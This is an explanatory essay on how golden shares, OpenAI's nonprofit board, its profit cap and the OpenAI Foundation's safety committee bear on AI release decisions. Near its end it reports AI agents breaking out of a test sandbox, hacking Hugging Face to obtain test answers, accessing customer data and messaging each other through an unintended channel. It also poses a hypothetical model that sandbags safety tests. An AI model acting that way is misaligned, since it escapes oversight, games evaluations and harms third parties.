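# Golden shares, benefit trusts and state stakes: which of them change safety decisions at AI laboratories

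## What are these control structures, and how could they change a safety decision?

At several AI laboratories, the companies that develop large AI models, another body holds power alongside the managers and investors. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company, which makes ChatGPT. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trustees with no financial stake elect most of the board. Chinese state bodies own about 1% of some Chinese technology companies, usually with a board seat. State-owned investment funds such as Abu Dhabi's MGX have bought stakes in laboratories abroad, and there are proposals for the US government to take stakes too.

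Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, trace the unusual arrangements at OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI to concerns over AI safety, so it is fair to judge such arrangements by their effect on safety decisions. A safety decision is a decision to train, test, release, delay, restrict or withdraw a model, or to change the company's safety rules, made at least partly because of risk. A body can hold a great deal of legal power over a company without ever affecting such a decision.

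### Who controls a company

A share carries several rights, including a vote and a claim on profits, which means dividends and part of the price if somebody buys the company. By default, voting and profit rights go together. Delaware law governs both OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic, and the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter gives each share one vote unless the company's charter (its founding document) provides otherwise. A charter can create one class of shares with ten votes each, another with none, and another that earns almost nothing but lets its holders choose half the board.

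Venture capital firms, which fund young companies, routinely use these tools. According to Fan and Nguyen, the investors usually take board seats and preferred shares, a class of shares whose privileges often include vetoes over major corporate actions.

A contract can give someone far more control over a company than their ownership stake would. In a Delaware case, the founder of a financial firm wanted to sell most of his stake and still run the firm. He signed a contract that required the firm to get his written approval for a long list of actions for as long as he and his affiliates held at least 10% of the shares. A pension fund sued, and the trial court struck down parts of the contract. In January 2026 the state's supreme court reversed that ruling because the fund had sued too late, as Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) report in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of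 Stockholder Agreement*. The legislature had meanwhile largely settled whether companies can make such agreements. The Delaware Code's *Powers* subchapter now allows a company to promise its stockholders that it will seek their consent before listed actions, or take or avoid particular actions, so long as the promise does not conflict with the charter.

Shareholder votes matter mainly because they elect directors. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter places a company's business under the direction of its board, which acts by majority vote. A charter may let one class of shares elect certain directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause. The board hires and fires the chief executive and can overrule management on almost anything. But it leaves most decisions to management, and the release of a model may never come before it.

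Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the company and its stockholders no matter who chose them, so a director chosen by a trust or a government cannot simply take orders from it. But courts rarely question directors' decisions. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out badly. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* calls this rule the centerpiece of the state's corporation law.

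### What a public benefit corporation has to do

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a public purpose named in the charter and the interests of the people its conduct materially affects. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter makes this requirement easy to meet. Directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. A balancing decision satisfies their duties if they were informed and disinterested and the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that read alarming test results would probably meet this standard whether it released the model or shelved it.

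Only stockholders can sue over the balancing duty, and they must own at least 2% of the shares, which is $2 billion of stock at a private company worth $100 billion. At a company listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is $2 million of stock if that is less than 2%. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic became a public company on November 19, 2026, so a fairly modest investment fund could now meet that minimum. The company must report on its public benefit every two years, and only to stockholders unless its charter or bylaws require more.

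The PBC form lets directors give public safety weight in its own right, whereas directors of an ordinary company who give up revenue for the sake of caution have to consider how stockholders will benefit. This helps a board that already wants to be careful, but it puts almost no pressure on a board that does not.

### The British golden share

A golden share is a share with little or no economic value that gives its holder, usually a government, a veto or another special right over a company. Golden shares spread in Britain in the 1980s, when the government was selling state companies to private investors and wanted to stop rivals or foreign buyers from taking them over soon afterwards. Jaguar, the car maker, is a typical example. Its articles of association (the British equivalent of a charter) barred anyone from holding more than 15% of the shares, and the golden share let a minister veto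 any change to that limit, as a minister explained in Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament. By December 1987 the government held golden shares in twelve companies, including British Telecom, British Gas and Rolls-Royce, according to a list in Hansard's *golden shares*.

In 1982 Nigel Lawson, the British energy secretary, created a golden share in Britoil, a North Sea oil company. He told Parliament that its powers would be "the most formidable deterrent" to any buyer the government found unacceptable. The powers applied only if someone bid for, or obtained, more than half of the company. The government could then call a shareholders' meeting and outvote everybody else on any resolution, as Lawson explained in Hansard (1988) for January 11. By then BP was trying to take over Britoil, and the Treasury had said that it would use the share to keep any bidder from controlling the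 board.

BP kept buying shares, and by February 1 it was on course to own nearly 54% of Britoil (Hansard 1988). On February 23 Lawson, now Chancellor of the Exchequer, announced a settlement that let BP keep the company (Hansard 1988). In return, BP undertook to raise exploration spending, to run much of its North Sea business from Glasgow, and not to cut total staff numbers in Glasgow and Aberdeen because of the takeover. It also agreed to choose Britoil's chairman and most of its non-executive directors jointly with the government. The government would not use its golden share as long as BP complied, but Lawson said ministers could still remove the entire board if it did not.

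John Smith, for the opposition, called this window dressing, since Britoil had lost the independence that the share was supposed to protect. The government gave up the share in 1990. According to Hansard (1990), the minister responsible told Parliament that BP had kept every promise, but his opponent doubted that BP had honored the spirit of its promises on jobs and pointed out that a select committee had wanted the government to keep the share.

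British golden shares gave the government a say in who owned a company but not in how it was run. A Treasury minister said they did not allow interference in a business's "day-to-day conduct" (Hansard, 1996). A government holding a standard British golden share in an AI laboratory could block a takeover but would have no formal say over the release of a model.

### Five routes to a decision, and ten days

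An outside holder can influence a safety decision by appointing directors, vetoing an action, receiving information, giving binding instructions, or weakening the profit motive. How well each works depends a lot on timing.

Larkmoor is an imaginary Delaware laboratory with seven directors. On a Monday, its management decides to release a new model ten days later. The company's testers have found that the model gives real help with breaking into industrial control systems. Management thinks its filters will be enough to prevent this misuse. The board is not due to meet before the release.

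If a trust elects four of the seven directors, those four have enough votes to order a delay, but the trustees cannot cast the votes for them. The directors must also meet, at least by conference call, because Delaware's default rules let a board act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing. If the four will not act, the trust can replace them. As the only holder of its class of shares, it could do this in an afternoon by signing a written consent, which the Delaware Code permits without a meeting or notice unless the charter forbids it. If the charter does forbid it, stockholders must have at least ten days' notice of a meeting, so the trust could not vote until the day of the release. The trustees also cannot begin any of this until somebody tells them. The power to appoint directors is therefore slow, and its main effect probably comes from choosing, years earlier,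 people who will ask to see test results.

A veto covers only the actions on its list. If a government holds a golden share in Larkmoor that covers mergers and large asset sales, it cannot veto the release, even if an official hears about it on the first day. The government could still bargain, as Britain did with BP, by hinting that it will make the next merger difficult. If the veto covered the release of dangerous models, management would have to ask for consent, so the holder would learn of the plan and could keep the model off the market by doing nothing. The weak point is the definition of "dangerous", because management first decides whether a model meets it.

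Another kind of investor mostly receives information. Suppose a sovereign fund owns 3% of Larkmoor in non-voting shares and gets quarterly accounts. It will learn about the model from the news. If it hears a rumor on the Monday, it can send a sworn demand for records, stating a proper purpose. The company can leave that demand unanswered for five business days before the fund may go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, which leaves about three days until the release. If the fund won, it would get mainly formal records such as board minutes and papers. It could get test results that never went to the board only on a much stricter showing. A director has much better access, with a right to examine the company's records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. Knowing about the release does not stop it, but any holder who has to make the first move needs to know about it.

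A binding instruction is the quickest way to change a safety decision. Delaware law lets a company's charter give some of the board's powers to other people, and it lets the company commit by contract to act or not to act. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has this kind of power over releases. If Larkmoor had a similar committee, and its rules required management to send over test results before every launch, the members could read them on Tuesday and order a halt on Wednesday. But the release would go ahead unless they acted, so a committee that was busy or saw only management's summary of the tests would let it through by default. If the committee held a veto instead, the release would be blocked until it approved.

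Weakening the profit motive requires nobody to act during the ten days, because any effect it has comes from what management and investors already stood to gain from each choice before the Monday. OpenAI once had a profit cap, which limited what an investor could earn and sent any excess to its nonprofit. Suppose Larkmoor had the same cap, and holding the model back for three months would cost $500 million in profit. If the investors had already reached their cap, that money would go to the nonprofit anyway, and they would have little reason to push for the launch. If they were still far below it, they would lose their full share, and the cap would make no difference to what happens next Thursday.

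### Telling a real power from a paper one

Four questions follow for any holder:

1. Does its power reach safety decisions?
2. Does it learn of them in time?
3. Has it acted?
4. Would management have decided the same anyway?

The answers determine which of three grades a power receives. It is *nominal* if its holder is not known to have exercised it, *used* if the holder has exercised it, and *decisive* if the evidence shows that its use changed the outcome.

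The last question, whether the power was decisive, is hard to answer even for the golden shares, which Parliament argued over in public. The government never cast its votes in Britoil, but it did use them to obtain promises. BP promised combined exploration spending of between £300 million and £325 million a year by 1990, against about £200 million in 1988. Alex Salmond, a Scottish MP, objected that the two companies together had spent more than that in 1985, and Lawson answered that the oil price had collapsed in between. Perhaps BP would have drilled more anyway. But BP also invited the government to help pick the chairman, and the power looks decisive there, because it is much harder to believe that a company with some 80% of Britoil's shares would have done so without the golden share.

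Even when a government refuses to give up a golden share, it can be unclear whether the refusal decided the outcome. In 1996 the trade secretary, Ian Lang, kept the golden shares in two electricity generators, which appeared to end the prospect of an American bid of more than £8 billion for one of them, National Power. Its share price fell at once, according to The Independent's *Lang's hold on golden shares stuns generators*. But the electricity regulator had warned earlier that week that he would oppose the bid, so it might have failed anyway.

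AI laboratories leave fewer public records. BP's letter of undertakings went into the House of Commons library, where anyone in Parliament could check it, but a laboratory's arguments over a release mostly stay private. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is very hard to know how well a company is governed when it has to make so little public.

Deterrence makes it even harder to tell whether a power changed a decision. Managers who expect a veto may drop a plan before anyone outside hears of it. A nominal power may therefore have had some effect, but we can't assume that it did. When the American company Arco sold its Britoil stake to BP, one MP said the golden share had deterred the foreign bidder, but BP had also just raised its offer, which might explain the sale. Settling such a case would require a dated record of what management meant to do before the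 holder stepped in, and evidence that it decided differently afterwards.

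## How did OpenAI's nonprofit board and profit cap work, and what happened in 2023?

More is on record about OpenAI than about most laboratories because its former directors and executives testified under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. Their testimony covers the years when a nonprofit board had full legal control of the company and a cap limited investors' returns. It also covers the five days in November 2023 when that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then agreed to reinstate him.

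### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a charity and expected donations to pay for its research. The cost of computing power soon made that unrealistic. GPT-3, its 2020 language model, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general.

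In March 2019 OpenAI therefore announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which could sell stakes to investors and give them to staff. The charity's board controlled it. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to its mission came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake" (OpenAI, 2019). Only a minority of directors could hold stakes at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, such as payouts.

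On paper, this gave the board about as much power over safety decisions as anyone could have. It could replace the chief executive or order a delay, and no investor had the votes to stop it. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with a like-minded organization, which might leave investors with nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritize.

### The cap in numbers

OpenAI negotiated the profit cap with each investor separately. For the first round it was 100 times the investment, so a firm that put in $10 million could get back at most $1 billion. Anything its stake earned beyond that belonged to the nonprofit.

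| The $10 million stake earns | Investor keeps | Nonprofit gets | Investor's part of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | nothing | all of it |
| $900 million | $900 million | nothing | all of it |
| $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $500 million | none |
| $50 billion | $1 billion | $49 billion | none |

Below $1 billion, the investor still gains the whole of every extra dollar, so the cap gives it no reason to accept a delay.

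The cap matters for extreme outcomes. OpenAI had these in mind, since it expected success to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe investors and staff. Suppose the same investor can back a careful strategy that earns $200 million for certain, or a reckless one with a 1% chance of earning $50 billion and a 99% chance of earning nothing. Without a cap, the reckless strategy looks better because it is worth $500 million on average. The cap reduces the top payoff to $1 billion and the average to $10 million, so the investor should prefer the careful strategy. But if the reckless strategy offers an even chance of earning $900 million or nothing, it is worth $450 million on average with or without the cap, and the investor will still prefer it. Most decisions about releasing a single product are probably more like this second gamble.

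Large investors were further from their limits. Later investors had different caps, and Microsoft, which first invested in 2019, was not in the round capped at 100 times, as Fortune (2019) reported. OpenAI expected later multiples to be lower. At 100 times, the $10 billion that Microsoft invested in 2023 would have had a ceiling of $1 trillion, about twice the company's value in October 2025. *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, published by Transformer, puts Microsoft's 27% stake at $135 billion, which implies that value. At 10 times, the ceiling would still have been $100 billion.

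According to 2023 press reports collected in the post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, the cap would also rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a $1 billion limit would reach roughly $2.1 billion after four years. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change when the post appeared.

### How the cap ended

OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would drop the cap. Altman said that easier access to capital would help it with mergers, acquisitions "and other normal things companies would do", according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI told the attorney general in a letter that month that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on OpenAI changing it soon.

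The change took effect with the restructuring that OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, announced on October 28 in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). Investors, employees and the nonprofit now all hold ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the old caps and received 26% of the company, plus a right to more shares if the valuation rises far enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, cited by Transformer, argued that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company.

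If OpenAI was worth about $3 billion when the first investors bought in, they would have reached the cap of 100 times their money at a valuation of roughly $300 billion, ignoring dilution from later share sales. The cap may therefore have started to matter for them just as it was removed. For safety decisions it was nominal, as there is no evidence that it ever affected a decision to release or withhold a model.

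### What the directors knew about releases

Much of what is publicly known about the board's work comes from *Musk v. Altman*. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. Ruwitch (2026) reported that he wanted up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit, both men removed and the for-profit company dismantled.

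Musk lost after a three-week trial in Oakland. On May 18, 2026, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had helped, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk said he would appeal, The American Bazaar reported. The jurors did not rule on the merits, Daily Sabah noted, so no court has decided which witnesses' sworn testimony to believe.

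Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, joined the board in late 2021. She testified that the directors learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, said the board voiced "extreme concern" that the company had released it without telling them. Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for Musk and has four children with him, but she and Toner agree that the board was not told beforehand.

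OpenAI and Microsoft created the Deployment Safety Board, which was separate from the nonprofit's board of directors, to review potentially risky models before release. Toner said the safety board's procedures became "less slapdash" over time (Local News Matters, 2026). But after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, she learned that Microsoft had put out a version without the safety board's approval.

According to Toner, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, also without a review by the safety board, and Altman told the directors that the model did not need one. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had reached the same conclusion. When a lawyer asked her whether that was true, she answered "No", according to AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*.

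Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had made the same allegation in a memo to other directors. But the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, shows that all his screenshots on the subject came from Murati. He had not spoken to the lawyer concerned and admitted he did not know whether Turbo had gone through the safety board. The allegation therefore rests mainly on Toner and Murati, each reporting what Altman told her. The trial did not settle whether the rules required a review of Turbo.

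Directors who learn of a launch from social media cannot delay it, whatever their legal powers. The board could have required management to show it every major model, with the test results, before release. No such requirement is publicly known, and the board eventually fired the chief executive.

### Five days in November

The board had six members by then: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Removing Altman required a majority of four, so every member except him and Brockman had to vote for it. Sutskever testified that he had been considering the removal for at least a year. It became feasible only after several departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

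The independent directors asked Sutskever to write a memo, and he produced 52 pages accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. He sent it as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about removing him, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

On Friday, November 17, the board fired Altman in a video call. It said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The board also removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit the same day. Murati became interim chief executive. By Saturday, sources were telling reporters that the board wanted both men back because of pressure from investors and employees, according to Fan and Nguyen. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch.

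That same weekend, the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger. Sutskever said that he opposed the idea and that the other directors were much more open to it. He said the talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles. According to Marketing AI Institute, Toner publicly disputed his account, denying that she had arranged the call or that the other directors had supported a merger.

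On Monday Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new research laboratory. The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated the two men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to everyone who wanted one, so they would have risked little by leaving. Murati's name was first on the letter, although most of the memo had come from her screenshots. She testified that Altman had been "creating chaos" but that she wanted him to stay because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", Khaleej Times reported.

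Sutskever, still a director, had changed sides and signed the letter too, but nobody else on that side had a vote. Microsoft had invested billions and supplied the supercomputers on which OpenAI trained its models, but it had no seat on the board. The executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would go against its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that letting it be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but that this was not such a case.

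Late on November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at first, but Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, later testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, according to Piedmont Exedra.

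### Why did the board do it?

One reading is that the directors acted because they could no longer oversee a company whose products might become dangerous. Toner testified that Altman gave them incomplete information about safety risks, and she listed his lack of candor and his "resistance to board oversight" among the grounds for removing him. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", at a time when the stakes for safety were about to rise. A source cited by Fan and Nguyen described a split in which Altman and Brockman favored commercial products, while Sutskever and his allies favored the nonprofit's mission.

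Altman's removal can also be read as a falling-out among colleagues. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that discussed criticism of OpenAI's safeguards, and Altman complained to her about it because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board and, at least at one point, supported the idea. A few weeks later he voted with her to remove Altman.

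The outside review's findings were closer to the second reading. The law firm WilmerHale, hired by a committee of the new board, found that the decision to remove Altman resulted from a breakdown in his relationship with the old board, and not from concerns about product safety or security, or the pace of development (quoted in 9to5Mac, 2024). According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm also found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

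WilmerHale's review deserves some weight because the firm had access that no outsider had, and its finding that the board acted within its rights was not what Altman's supporters had been saying. But its client was a board that existed because of Altman's return. OpenAI released only a summary, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) reported, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers dealt with the testimony about the safety board.

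The two readings also overlap. If Toner is right, the directors distrusted Altman partly over whether models had gone through safety review, which could fairly be called either a breakdown of trust or a safety problem. Stokel-Walker noted in November 2026 that the precise reasons for Altman's removal were still contested.

On either reading, the dismissal was not itself a safety decision. The board is not known to have delayed, restricted or withdrawn any model, and GPT-4 Turbo was already out. The board did use its power to dismiss the chief executive, but that power was not decisive, because the dismissal was reversed within five days.

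### Could the board have won?

A familiar argument in corporate law is that a board cannot keep control of a company for long if other people supply its money and staff. Conflict between the board and those people is less likely in an ordinary startup, because investors have board seats that give them influence over who runs the company, as Fan and Nguyen explain. OpenAI's investors had no board seats. When the directors did something that threatened the company's value, investors and staff could not outvote them, so they used their ability to leave as leverage.

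The events of November fit this argument closely. Nobody overturned the dismissal in court or outvoted the directors. The board's legal right to act had not changed since Friday, but by Tuesday about 96% of the workforce was threatening to leave, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. The directors could have stayed in charge, but they risked losing almost all their employees.

It is less clear that money motivated the staff. Employees held stakes whose value depended on OpenAI's survival, and a group of nonprofits and labor leaders later told California's attorney general that the employees had acted to protect those stakes. OpenAI called the claim outrageous and said there was "zero support" for it. Both sides may be partly right, since people can be loyal to a leader and also want to keep their shares. If loyalty was the main cause, the board would still have lost had employees held no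 stakes.

The best reply is that these directors handled the dismissal badly, so their defeat tells us little about nonprofit control in general. WilmerHale found that they acted on a shortened timetable and did not warn key stakeholders, investigate fully or let Altman respond. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo repeated claims from Murati that Altman had been pushed out of an earlier job and that Brockman had essentially been fired from one, and he checked neither claim with the people involved. He had not expected the employees to "feel strongly either way". The board's public explanation was one vague sentence about candor, and Murati, whom it had chosen as interim chief executive, was soon pressing it for a better explanation.

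Sutskever's criticism deserves somewhat less weight because he ended up supporting Altman's return, still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. OpenAI's own counsel asked the questions that drew out these answers. But WilmerHale's findings also support his criticism, and even a director who fully believed in the dismissal would have to admit that it would have helped to win over Murati and the main investor first.

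I find this reply only half convincing, because some of the bad preparation came from the structure itself.

The directors relied on management for most of their information. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure was meant to resist investor pressure, but it only worked if the company's leaders kept the board informed. Once the directors suspected Altman of misleading them, consulting Microsoft or a wide circle of executives risked tipping him off. They kept their plan secret until Friday, which left them without allies on Saturday. A more experienced board would have handled this better, perhaps by hiring its own lawyers to investigate over several months, but it would have faced the same problem.

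The board's defeat is strong evidence that a board cannot easily dismiss a popular chief executive against the wishes of the staff, but much weaker evidence that it could not stop a release. Employees threatened to resign because they had lost a leader they wanted back. If the board had instead ordered a model held for three months while testers finished their work, everyone would have kept the same boss and the same job, so a walkout by 670 people seems very unlikely.

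Financial pressure did not end the nonprofit's control of OpenAI in 2025, although it had prevailed over the board in 2023. Investors in the company's two most recent funding rounds had reportedly obtained the right to claw back $26.6 billion, plus interest, if OpenAI did not shed nonprofit control by certain deadlines, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. The nonprofit lost the profit cap but kept the right to appoint and remove the directors. The board announced that decision after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities and could have challenged the restructuring. The directors had no such backing when they faced the investors and staff in 2023.

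## What can the OpenAI Foundation stop, and what has it stopped?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 after making OpenAI promise that its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control over safety. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, recorded these promises in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI (California Department of Justice, 2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained nearly the same promises, according to *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025). Delaware law makes her the representative of a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

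### What the Foundation controls

The Foundation's Class N shares in OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company, let it appoint and remove the company's directors for as long as it holds them. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). That campaign opposed the restructuring, and its organizers include a former OpenAI employee and the advocacy group Encode AI. Investors could therefore remove a director they found too cautious, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

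The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell itself or its main assets, weaken the Class N shares, or create most new kinds of shares that can vote on directors. These powers resemble those of a British golden share because they protect control of the company and do not cover model releases.

On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's charter allows directors to consider only the mission, and forbids the usual balancing of public purpose against stockholders' returns. If holding a model back for two months would cost $1 billion in revenue, the directors could not count that loss to stockholders as a reason to release it.

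A director could still argue that the lost revenue would have paid for safety research, or that a less careful rival would take the lead, and both arguments are about the mission. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the company's mission and its commercial success as advancing together. A director who believes that can restate most commercial reasons as mission reasons, and a court would find it hard to tell the difference. The rule probably does more to protect a cautious board from angry investors than to restrain a hasty board.

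The Foundation has its most direct power through its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The SSC can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. For example, a model might score just under the danger threshold in every test, while the testers suspect that it recognized the tests and deliberately underperformed. The SSC could block its release even though management would break no internal rule by releasing it.

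Its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He is not allowed to sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive the same safety information as its directors.

### Who can enforce the promises

Bonta can take a dispute under the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum applies only to his office and OpenAI, so a customer or an employee could not sue under it, and it lists no penalties. Not For Private Gain points out that the attorneys general can also act under charity law, for example if the SSC let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. They would have to prove that motive, usually after the model's release.

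The Foundation must give Bonta at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, a material cut in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts to review any of these changes at the Foundation's expense. But he has no veto, so he would have to persuade a judge to stop the change.

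The SSC, the committee that can halt a release, has weaker protection. OpenAI must tell Bonta in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't specify how many days' notice it must give. Senior company executives must also be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of one of the Foundation's committees must be available twice a year.

Much about the SSC's authority has not been publicly defined. The memorandum refers to a written decision by the nonprofit's board from September 15, 2024, which OpenAI has not released. The memorandum also required the Foundation and the company to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, but that contract is not public either. A later review, Not For Private Gain (2026), noted that OpenAI had not explained how it interprets "safety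 and security".

The contract's wording could decide whether a release needs the SSC's approval or goes ahead unless the committee objects. It could also decide whether the committee can stop a training run or a test. The committee's mandate covers "model development and deployment", which sounds broad enough to cover both. But the strongest measure named in the memorandum is halting a release, and a lawyer for management could argue that the committee's power goes no further.

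### Astra's path to release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out its internal rules for dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff, judges whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. The chief executive, or somebody he designates, receives the group's recommendation and makes management's decision on release. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

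Outsiders could follow only part of this process for OpenAI's model Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a preliminary finding that Astra might have reached the framework's "critical" level for cyberattacks. It paused some of the model's training and testing while it strengthened security. The Safety Advisory Group is responsible for judging whether a model has reached that level, but its recommendation on Astra is not public. OpenAI released Astra in early September.

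By September 1 OpenAI had settled on the critical rating. It listed the safeguards it was using, including isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and more monitoring. It also said it planned to release Astra soon. Under the framework, this was up to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or his designate.

The SSC, which came next, has the final say over releases such as Astra's, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. OpenAI released the model within days, so the committee must have approved it or at least chosen not to stop it. There is no public record of what its members read, how long they took, or whether they asked for changes.

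Astra's release was also a hard case under OpenAI's own rules. The framework calls for stopping development once a model reaches the critical level, and OpenAI was supposed to add suitable safeguards to it before any model reached that level. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not added them when it rated Astra critical. The SSC has the power to overrule management for decisions like this one, so its reasons here would be more informative than its reasons for a dozen routine approvals.

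### Two requests for a delay

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review also ended up delaying a model. Not For Private Gain reports that he also said nobody had pushed back when the SSC used its authority.

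Kolter's trial testimony is evidence that the nonprofit has influenced the company. Before the trial, a skeptic could reasonably doubt that it had any real control. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the company. The testimony also shows that oversight has changed since 2022, when the old board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, because a committee that conducts a final review knows about a release before it happens.

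He did not specify in his testimony which models were delayed, when, for how long or because of what risks. His words would fit a two-day delay to finish a report or a three-month delay to fix a serious flaw. The SSC's written authority dates from September 2024, so the two formal requests probably fall in the 20 months before the trial, but either could have come before the restructuring. It is also unclear whether the SSC has ever refused a release outright.

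There is no good reason to doubt that the requests happened. Kolter was describing his own committee's work, in a case where OpenAI's lawyers had a strong incentive to show that nonprofit oversight was real. But he was under oath, and he gave a specific number that OpenAI's records could contradict.

The SSC has therefore used its power over releases. Whether that power has been decisive depends on what management would have done otherwise. If management was ready to launch a model that had reached final review, a request for a delay very likely moved the date. Kolter's remark that requests for data were "actually causing a delay" supports this. But the lack of pushback may mean that management already had doubts or that the delays were too short to fight over. The committee probably changed the timing of some releases, but the evidence does not show that it changed what OpenAI released or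 how safe those releases were.

The SSC also seems to have held models back without anything like the staff revolt of 2023.

### The Hugging Face incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during cybersecurity tests. The models were running as agents, which can carry out long tasks with little human direction, and they got out of an isolated test environment. Hugging Face found that they had been trying to get the answers to a test and had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

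OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the tests. The dates below come mainly from Not For Private Gain, which drew on OpenAI's reports and press coverage.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| From May 12 | Agents working on separate tasks exchange messages through a channel nobody intended them to have. An OpenAI team notices that month but does not grasp the significance. |
| June 27 | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to a test and advise that stopping it is not required. |
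| July 4 | Agents crash an internal server. OpenAI repairs it. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the cybersecurity tests. |
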